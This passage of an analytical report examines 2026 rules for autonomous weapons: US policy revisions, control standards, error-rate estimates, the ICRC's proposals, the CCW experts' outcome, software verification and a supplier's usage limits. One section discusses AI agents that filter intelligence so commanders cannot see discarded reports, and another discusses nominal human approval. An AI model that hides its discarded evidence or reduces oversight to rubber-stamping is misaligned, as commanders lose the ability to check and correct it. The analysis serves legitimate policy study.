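| A supervised drone that a unit has modified in the field to choose vehicles itself | Yes, if the operator has a full view and enough time | No, unless officials approve or waive review | Yes, after testing and a legal review |

Each standard is strictest on a different point. Meaningful human control has the strictest requirements for what happens during an attack, the directive for who must approve the weapon, and the draft for what the weapon may target.

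### An American policy under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and also for faster adoption. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the risk that a rapid update would shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes to the directive's definitions.

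Congress may write the standard into law. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee endorsed in June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and weapons that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The second phrase may add little protection, because a commander can be responsible for an attack without judging anything about it.

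American targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved without announcement in April 2026. The revision foresees systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The word "appropriate" could cover either practice, so the standard depends heavily on the reviews and tests behind it.

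### Tracking and tracing

None of the three phrases includes a test for whether somebody really has control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control, neither of which requires a person to approve each attack.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The "system" includes the people and procedures around the weapon as well as its software. Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others could rightly hold them responsible.

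Suppose howitzers in a valley are shelling a town, and an officer launches the munition from the table to find them. Changing one fact at a time shows what the munition tracks. If the vehicle below is a tractor, good software will leave it alone. But software that looks only for vehicles will still attack a howitzer if a family is sheltering beside it or if its crew is waving a white flag.

Better software is one remedy. Another is to give the officer live video and a radio link. The officer could then respond to the family, and the system as a whole would track that reason. The officer could also search only ground that civilians have left, which would deal with the family but not with the white flag.

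The tracing condition is met if the officer knows that the munition cannot recognise people, knows who lives in the valley and accepts responsibility for the launch. It may fail if only the developer knows about the software and only the officer knows about the villagers, just as nobody had all the relevant information in the ambulance case.

A system can meet either condition without the other. If an officer launched the munition knowing that it would not respond to the family's presence, the officer would be easy to hold responsible, so the system would meet the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. A weapon that reliably avoided harming families for reasons that nobody could understand would satisfy tracking but not tracing.

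The account does not settle whose reasons count when a commander's need for speed conflicts with a villager's need for caution. It also sets no threshold for how many of the relevant reasons a system must respond to, and no soldier responds to all of them. It works better as a way to find what a system lacks than as a legal test.

### What the officer can foresee

The measures in the December draft are more practical, and most of them make a weapon's effects easier to foresee. Suppose the valley covers 100 square kilometres and contains 80 civilian vehicles when the officer launches the munition, and 60 more arrive each hour. For up to two hours, the munition inspects every vehicle in the valley, and it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a howitzer. Unless it finds a real howitzer first, it has about an 18% chance of attacking one of the 200 civilian vehicles present during those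 two hours (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18).

The table shows what happens when the officer changes the limits. It assumes that traffic is spread evenly and that the munition would mistake one civilian vehicle in 100 for a military truck, because the two look more alike.

| Target type | Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles inspected | Share already there at launch | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
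| Military trucks | 100 km² | 2 hours | 200 | 40% | 87% |
| Howitzers | 100 km² | 2 hours | 200 | 40% | 18% |
| Howitzers | 25 km² | 2 hours | 50 | 40% | 5% |
| Howitzers | 100 km² | 30 minutes | 110 | 73% | 10% |
| Howitzers | 25 km² | 30 minutes | about 28 | 73% | 3% |

Limiting the target type has the largest effect here. Limiting the area reduces the number of vehicles analysts have to check before launch from 80 to 20, but most of the vehicles the munition inspects will still arrive later. With a shorter search, most of them are already there when the officer decides, so a recent drone video could show them.

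A limit on the number of engagements makes no difference to a single munition that destroys itself when it strikes. The limit matters if the officer launches ten with the same software, because they could all make the same mistake. If they had to stop after two strikes until a person had checked the results, the worst case would be two mistaken attacks instead of ten, but some real howitzers might escape during the check.

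These estimates hold only while the mission stays the same. If the munition moves to the next valley after finding nothing, or learns a broader target profile in flight, the 18% no longer applies. The draft therefore says that a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. It does not define "significantly". Shifting the search by 100 metres probably would not count, but adding fuel trucks to the targets surely would.

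An officer who can switch the munition off has to foresee less. If refugees enter the valley after 40 minutes, an officer with a radio link can end the search. But the draft calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so a timer alone seems to satisfy it, and a timer set for two hours would not help the refugees. Even a radio link may not help once the attack begins. If the final dive lasts 15 seconds and the officer needs 20 to understand the picture, the munition has to send a warning before it dives.

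All these estimates depend on an error rate that has to come from testing. To be 95% confident that the munition mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, testers would have to show it about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Those vehicles would also have to resemble the traffic in the valley. The draft calls for realistic simulations, and for training that teaches operators and commanders a weapon's limits. Without that training, the officer might not know that the error rate covers tractors but not families.

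### Certification before use

Heller thinks human control during an attack is the wrong goal. Supervisors trust machines too much or too little, and they find it hard to stay alert while nothing happens and then react at once. He expects faster weapons to make supervision even harder. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", an idea he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings.

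In certification, people first choose a lawful target, group of targets or class of targets, then apply Heller's usual test, that the weapon must do at least as well as soldiers. Heller argues that they will usually make these decisions better than a supervisor would, because they decide before the fighting, when they have time to reason slowly, consult others and examine alternatives.

Having time helps, but it does not guarantee a good decision, as the long-standing error about the school in Minab showed. Early decisions also rest on older information. A certificate issued on Monday cannot establish that a valley will be free of refugees on Thursday, so an officer must check conditions again at launch. That officer may be under fire and as tired as the soldiers in Heller's own examples.

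Certification also depends on institutions carrying it out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and surveillance tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said that project requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, so the results do not show that the Pentagon will field them without monitoring. But the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

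Certification and control are also more compatible than Heller suggests. The munition could be certified as good enough to hunt howitzers in open country for 30 minutes. Limits on area and time would then keep it within the tested conditions. If the munition has a working link, letting the officer stop it adds little burden and guards against some of the problems the testers missed.

### Command instead of control

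Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object that meaningful human control assumes simple machines and people who micro-manage them. They propose that people command advanced machines roughly as officers command subordinates. Their model is mission command, which grew out of Prussian practice and has been adopted by NATO as its command philosophy. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired result, the constraints and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result.

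In the valley, control might be the order "attack howitzers in these 25 square kilometres for 30 minutes", while command might be "stop the shelling of the town, and do not endanger civilians". The broader order would let a machine adapt if the guns moved, but it would also let the machine decide whether to attack an ammunition truck, a radio post or a bridge, so the officer could foresee much less of what it would do. Adding enough constraints to restore that foresight would bring the order close to control again.

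Mission command also relies on trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines meet some of its principles only in some contexts. A lieutenant can ask what the commander meant by a vague order, refuse to do something unlawful and be tried for a crime. Trust in a machine can rest only on its past performance in similar conditions. Human command therefore seems a reasonable way to describe a commander's relationship with a mixed force of people and machines, but a poor replacement for limits on what the machines may attack.

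### Brief approvals, jamming and swarms

If an officer took 20 seconds to approve a target that software proposed, the approval would fail the condition that a person must have enough time to think, and might well fail tracking and tracing. But the other two standards might not cover it. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system, and it exempts weapons from senior review if an operator selects their targets. The December draft covers only autonomous weapons. Certification could help if testers examined the officer and the software together, under combat time limits.

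Jamming makes it impossible to supervise a munition or call it off. A strict standard of meaningful human control would forbid launching the munition where an enemy might cut the link, which would rule out much of the front in Ukraine. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to stop or ask for help if it cannot finish within its limits, but a munition that loses its link may still be able to finish within them, so designers have to choose whether it continues. An enemy with a jammer could defeat a munition that always stops, or remove the officer's control over one that always continues. A sensible compromise is to let the munition continue only where its users could have justified launching it without a link, such as over an empty sea or for a few minutes against a clearly military target. Certification before use works best under jamming because it does not depend on communications.

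Even when the link works, one officer may not be able to approve a swarm's strikes individually in time. If 50 munitions each find a target at the same moment, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each will need almost 17 minutes. Targets might leave in that time, and the officer would be tempted to approve them all at once. The officer can still control the swarm as a group by setting one boundary, capping the total number of strikes and keeping a command that stops every munition. Hepworth and colleagues' approach suits this kind of work. But testers cannot certify a swarm by testing one munition, because munitions that share information may concentrate on a place or target that none would have chosen alone. The directive requires testers to look for such unanticipated behaviour.

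### When AI agents interpret the evidence

All of these approaches assume that the officer starts with a reasonably accurate picture of the battlefield. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents could undermine that assumption. An AI agent is a system built around a large language model that plans its own steps, uses other software, checks the results and tries again. Davidovic is most concerned about agents that combine intelligence from many sources or manage a battle.

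In Davidovic's example, a commander believes a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent might detect that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, then name the most likely truck and explain why. Older software could have handled this request only if somebody had programmed the goal in advance. An agent can also send a sensor to look again, choose between two conflicting reports, and divide a broad order into smaller goals.

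These abilities are useful, but they move decisions away from people. Suppose the commander now plans to attack the other trucks. The commander does not know which reports the agent discarded, or whether blue tarpaulins are common in the area. Even a long, careful review of the agent's summary might not reveal either. Davidovic concludes that some agents are incompatible with the human judgement and control that the GGE requires, and that armies cannot justifiably use them for these tasks in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

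It is unclear how far armies have already gone in using AI agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, has a language-model agent at its centre. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 explicitly calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". According to NDTV, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of agents in June and said it would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

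Davidovic's conclusion may be too broad. Commanders have always relied on analysts to decide which reports matter, and few examine the raw intelligence themselves. An agent that helps an analyst search, while the analyst checks the important sources, need not replace anyone's judgement. The argument is strongest when the agent's summary is the only account available and nobody has time to question it.

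The December draft might cover some of these systems. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so the parts need not be in one machine. An agent that chose a truck and directed a drone to attack it would probably be part of such a weapon. If an officer approved the strike, the draft would probably not cover the same agent, even if it had supplied all the officer's information about the target.

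Davidovic considers a ban on using these agents to combine intelligence and manage battles, but rejects it as unrealistic. At a minimum, armies could require agents to record which sources they discarded and which sensors they redirected. Before an attack on the trucks, someone could also look at video that had not passed through the agent. That check would take time, and an army that adopted agents mainly for speed would be tempted to skip it.

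## What rules follow, and what have states agreed?

Governments could rely on existing law, require proof that an autonomous weapon performs at least as well as people, require human control, prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, or ban them all. By December 2026 they had agreed on a description of these weapons and some general principles, but not on new binding rules.

### Existing law or proof of performance

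International humanitarian law already prohibits attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. Russia thinks this law is enough. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate told a September 2026 meeting preparing the CCW's Review Conference that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

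Relying on existing law means assuming that armies can apply it to new weapons without much disagreement, and that an otherwise lawful attack is no worse because software chose the target. General rules do not go out of date when the technology changes, while a list of prohibited designs could tempt armies to treat everything else as permitted.

Under this option, states check compliance mainly through legal reviews of their own weapons, which they rarely publish. The option's main weakness is that lawyers disagree about what the law requires. One army could let a munition search for ten minutes and another for two days, and both could say they were complying. Austria warned the meeting about a "myriad of national approaches". Even the United States, which does not want a treaty, said states needed to explain in more detail how existing rules apply.

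Heller's test would make the state prove that its weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same setting. The test assumes that error rates can be measured for both the weapon and the soldiers, and that reducing unlawful attacks matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Russia shares Heller's hope that machines will do better than soldiers, but rejects additional requirements.

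Checking compliance would take large trials. Suppose soldiers mistakenly attack one civilian vehicle in 200 and a weapon mistakenly attacks one in 400. Testers would have to show the soldiers and the weapon about 9,400 civilian vehicles each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They might have to repeat much of this after a major software update. The main weakness is that the state would be assessing its own compliance, with secret data and no reliable figures for its soldiers' mistakes in real combat.

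### Human control, two tiers or a full ban

Almost every government says that people must keep control. The requirement appeals both to those who want fewer mistakes and to those who think only a person should decide to kill. It works only if the person has enough time and information to make a difference. Inspectors could check whether a weapon has a working stop command and whether its operators were trained to use it, but it would be harder to check whether an operator had thought carefully about an attack. An army could therefore meet the requirement on paper by having operators approve attacks without properly considering them.

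The two-tier approach would prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the others. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and the ICRC want a treaty along these lines. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument of some kind, though they do not all agree on what it should prohibit.

The two-tier approach assumes that lawmakers can sort weapons by risk, for example by what they target, but it does not require everyone to share an ethical premise. Inspectors could check some prohibitions by examining a weapon's design, but the conditions on permitted weapons would be as hard to check as human control. The main weakness is that states can agree on two tiers but put almost no weapons in the prohibited one. If that tier covers only weapons that could never be used lawfully, it prohibits nothing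 new.

A full ban would cover every weapon that selects its own targets. It suits people who think a machine should never choose whom to kill, and those who expect armies to abuse any exception. Sparrow has defended a treaty banning these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign, wants to prohibit only those that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, A News reports.

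Inspectors enforcing a full ban would not have to measure accuracy, but they would still have to distinguish autonomous drones from remotely piloted ones, and the two may differ only in their software. A full ban's main weakness is that it would cover weapons few people object to, such as the automatic guns ships use to shoot down missiles. Exempting such weapons would turn the ban into a two-tier rule.

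The table applies the five options to particular cases. The two-tier column includes two additions that the ICRC has proposed.

| Case | Existing law | Proof of performance | Human control | Two tiers with the ICRC's additions | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against missiles | Allowed | Allowed, because people are too slow | Allowed if the crew limits its use | Allowed with limits | Banned |
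| Munition that hunts radars | Allowed where it can be used lawfully | Allowed where tests support it | Allowed if limits make its effects foreseeable | Allowed with limits | Banned |
| Munition that hunts supply vans | Allowed only if it can tell military use from civilian use | Allowed if it does this as well as soldiers | Depends on what the operator knows | Banned | Banned |
| Drone that hunts soldiers | Disputed | Allowed if it also recognises the wounded as well as soldiers do | Depends on what the operator knows | Banned | Banned |
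| Software that proposes people for an officer to approve | Allowed if the officer obeys the law | Not covered unless the test includes software | Allowed if the officer really decides | Not covered | Not covered |

### The ICRC's two additions

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed adding two provisions to the GGE's draft. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty banning them. The prohibition would cover a drone that searches for human shapes, but not a munition that searches for tanks, even though tanks have crews.

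The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. An autonomous munition could not search for civilian vans, but a pilot could still watch a van, establish that it was carrying ammunition and attack it.

The ICRC bases both proposals on the risk of hitting someone or something that the law protects. It also warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people, and that governments could use them outside war.

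One objection to the first proposal is that soldiers are lawful targets. Suppose infantry are attacking a trench across open ground that all civilians have left, and jamming prevents the defenders from steering their drones. Autonomous drones could stop the attack, and without them more defenders might die. Heller would add that if machines ever became better than soldiers at sparing civilians and the wounded, the ban would lead to more deaths.

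The second proposal could encourage armies to move more supplies in civilian vehicles, which they already do to some extent. If autonomous munitions are allowed to target military trucks but not vans, an army will use more vans, and enemy pilots may become more suspicious of every van.

These disadvantages are real, but both proposals still allow attacks on lawful targets if a person chooses each one. The disadvantages are therefore greatest where jamming or speed makes that choice impossible. The case for the first proposal seems stronger, because even in a field with no civilians, a soldier may be wounded or surrendering by the time the drone arrives. A narrow exception for missile defence would not help the infantry defenders, so states that expect to fight outnumbered have a serious reason to resist.

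The second proposal was once closer to agreement. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft included a limit of this kind, but the limit was gone by July 2026. Article 36, the disarmament group that published *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, thought a ban on targeting people was critical but unlikely in the near term.

### What the experts agreed in September

The GGE finished its work in Geneva on the night of 4 September 2026. Its final report contains "elements of an instrument" but is not itself binding. The United Nations disarmament office lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

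The adopted text keeps the broad description of an autonomous weapon and confirms that international humanitarian law applies. It requires control and human judgement in order to comply with the law, and the basic measures it lists for this include ensuring that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. It also includes measures against bias and affirms that accountability cannot pass to a machine. France and Spain said the text preserved the two-tier structure, while Cuba thought it had been lost.

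Much of the detail disappeared in the final two days. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing and other matters. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final text dropped all four, along with its references to ethical considerations and to design and development. Its scope also shrank from international law in general to IHL. In its account of the outcome, Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text.

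Norway regretted that the text no longer required human authorisation for major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the loss of a requirement to repeat legal reviews after a weapon was modified. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

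Removing the predictability requirement makes a dangerous weapon harder to challenge before anyone uses it, although existing law still prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Suppose two weapons each mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. The first makes its mistakes at random, while nearly all of the second's mistakes involve one kind of farm trailer, which it attacks every time. A commander can estimate the risk from the first, but the second could destroy a whole convoy of farmers. A predictability requirement would have given reviewers a clear reason to reject the second weapon, even though its average error rate was the same.

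The requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's expected effects may partly serve the same purpose, but how much depends on how states read it. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye said that the word "must" in it only reflected obligations each state already had, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye also said that the references to human control set no new standard and did not require constant direct control. On that reading, the text's main achievement is its shared description of the weapons.

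The American delegation valued the text more highly, praising the description for explaining what is distinctive about these weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement as a critical advance. The ICRC welcomed the principles but said the group had missed an opportunity to turn them into guidance for developers and users. Both assessments are reasonable. States had argued for a decade about what they were discussing and now have an answer, but the text offers little help to an officer deciding how long a munition may search.

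### Two more years

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). CCW decisions need the consent of all 128 parties, so a single government could block the proposal.

Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately stalled while the American delegation looked for a compromise, RBC-Ukraine reports. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections. On 21 November, after talking all night, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's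 *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Anews reports that the experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes further than the previous mandate, which was limited to elements of an instrument. But a state that opposes a treaty can still block one again in 2028.

| State | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of human control |
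| United States | Prefers something closer to guidelines, with more detailed work on how existing law applies |
| Israel | Opposed binding commitments, but was ready to continue talks in the CCW |
| China | Supported developing rules within the CCW, and was reportedly willing to consider a new protocol |
| Türkiye | The experts' text should not become the basis for a binding instrument |
| Austria | Wanted negotiations on a protocol, because more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes |
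| Brazil | Wanted a binding protocol and rejected another round of talks without a mandate to negotiate |

China's position is the least clear. In September its delegate asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone, which could mean a treaty or more talks. Even if China is willing to consider a protocol, it is largely unclear which weapons it would agree to prohibit.

The American position hardened during 2026. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, quotes a senior diplomat who said this happened over six months, and reports that the United States formally approached at least six countries for support. India also favoured guidelines, and worried that new rules could stigmatise a technology or hinder legitimate research.

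*The Guardian* listed France, Germany and Britain among the opponents of a binding law, although France and Germany had joined a 2025 statement that the draft was ready for negotiation. These positions would be compatible if the two countries wanted to negotiate a non-binding instrument. In September France said that a mandate to negotiate was possible but that it would accept another mandate if consensus required it.

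### Could the majority go ahead?

According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026. By September it was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW.

A vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, suggests still wider support. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. That was almost as many as had voted for the Assembly's milder resolution in 2025. But the new resolution is not binding, and it is easier for states to vote for an instrument than to accept limits on their own weapons.

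Enough states may already support negotiations to call a conference without consensus. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 agree, a negotiating conference opens to all states. Seventy parties want negotiations, five more than needed, though some of them may not want to use this route. South Africa, for example, supports negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW. Even if a majority called a conference, no state would have to join the protocol it produced.

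States could instead write a separate treaty, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Singapore objects that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that make and use the most advanced weapons. A treaty among willing states could still stop its members from buying prohibited weapons and make it harder for manufacturers to find customers. It would do much less to protect civilians in a war between two states that had refused to join.

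### Software and approvals outside the rules

None of the proposals before the CCW would regulate most decision-support systems. Software such as Maven generally falls outside the experts' description if a person must approve each strike. That description has also narrowed in one respect: a 2025 version covered systems that could "select and engage" a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, while the December draft covered those that could "identify, select, and engage" one. A maker might argue that its weapon does not qualify because separate software identifies the target, but the draft's reference to a "functionally integrated combination" of components would help to counter that argument.

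An army could also avoid the rules by building a drone that cannot fire until someone presses an approval button. The description probably would not cover such a drone, even if the operator always pressed the button without looking.

A rule against nominal approval would have to require armies to measure how well approval catches errors. Recording how long officers spend on each target would help, but inserting false targets into realistic exercises would be a better test. If officers approved 50 out of 50 false targets, their commanders could be 95% confident that such officers catch at most about 6% of errors of that kind (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The army would then have to give them more time or better information, or stop calling their approval a safeguard. The same test could be used for supervised autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

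### How could anyone verify software?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software will wait for an operator's approval. An army could show them a drone that does, then install different software after they leave. Physical evidence sometimes helps, as it did when specialists found no way for an operator to control Russia's V2U. But most drones have a radio, and its presence does not show that anyone uses it to choose targets.

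Reading the software would not be enough either. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them how the system will treat an ambulance. States are also unwilling to share such information. Türkiye stated for the record that the experts' report should not require anyone to disclose source code or training data.

Inspectors could avoid some of this secrecy problem with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a whole program that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program. A state would run its targeting software on test images chosen by the inspectors, who would see the results but not the code. The inspectors would record the program's fingerprint. Later they would visit a base without warning, pick drones at random and check that the fingerprints match.

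If an army had secretly changed the software on 5% of a large drone fleet, inspectors who checked 60 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the army had changed only 1%, the chance would fall to about 45%. These figures assume that the inspectors arrive before anyone can restore the approved software and that the army has not hidden any drones. Few armies would accept surprise visits in wartime, when violations are most likely.

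Investigators could more realistically examine records after a suspicious attack. A weapon could log its software version, the limits on its search and any human approval, then send the log to a secure archive before striking. Records would not prevent the first unlawful attack, and the state would still control the archive. But if a treaty required them, a state that could not produce them would have to explain why. The September text no longer includes traceability, which would have been an obvious basis for requiring these records.

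### Armed groups

Armed groups must obey IHL when they fight in a war, but they do not join treaties or submit weapons for legal review. The UN human rights office warned before the Review Conference that autonomous weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to such groups and to criminals unless states prohibited these weapons. A group could buy commercial drones and adapt available recognition software, so no treaty could keep the technology from every group.

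States can still affect how capable and numerous these weapons become. A group that builds a few unreliable drones is less dangerous than one that captures thousands of tested ones from an army. Rules about production, storage and sales would therefore matter more here than rules about use. Armenia asked for the experts' text to address transfers and the risk of diversion, but the revised draft did not. Removing the references to design and development widened this gap.

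A ban on weapons that target people could reduce the risk by discouraging states from mass-producing them. Armies can defend against drones that hunt people without having such drones themselves, by jamming them or shooting them down. The ICRC's additions would allow autonomous weapons to do the shooting, because the targets are drones. This weakens the argument that a ban would put law-abiding armies at a disadvantage because armed groups will build the weapons anyway.

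### Limits set by a supplier

A company that makes AI can also restrict how an army uses it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related one.

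The dispute shows that a supplier can set a stricter limit than the law does, and that a government can make doing so expensive. The limit binds only that supplier's customers. If one supplier refuses, an army can turn to a competitor or to a model whose weights anyone can download. The limit may still delay a project if the alternatives are worse or if the army has already built its systems around the first supplier's model.

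Enforcement is also difficult because a company that cannot see exactly how a customer uses its model, as Anthropic could not in Iran, has to rely on the customer's word. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would also still allow the model to be used to summarise intelligence for an officer who then approved a strike in seconds.

A government can reasonably object to a private company setting limits on national defence, since voters cannot remove the company's executives. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and it has no duty to sell the model for a use it considers unsafe. Legislation could require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses to the military and to independent testers, while leaving elected representatives to decide which weapons to prohibit.
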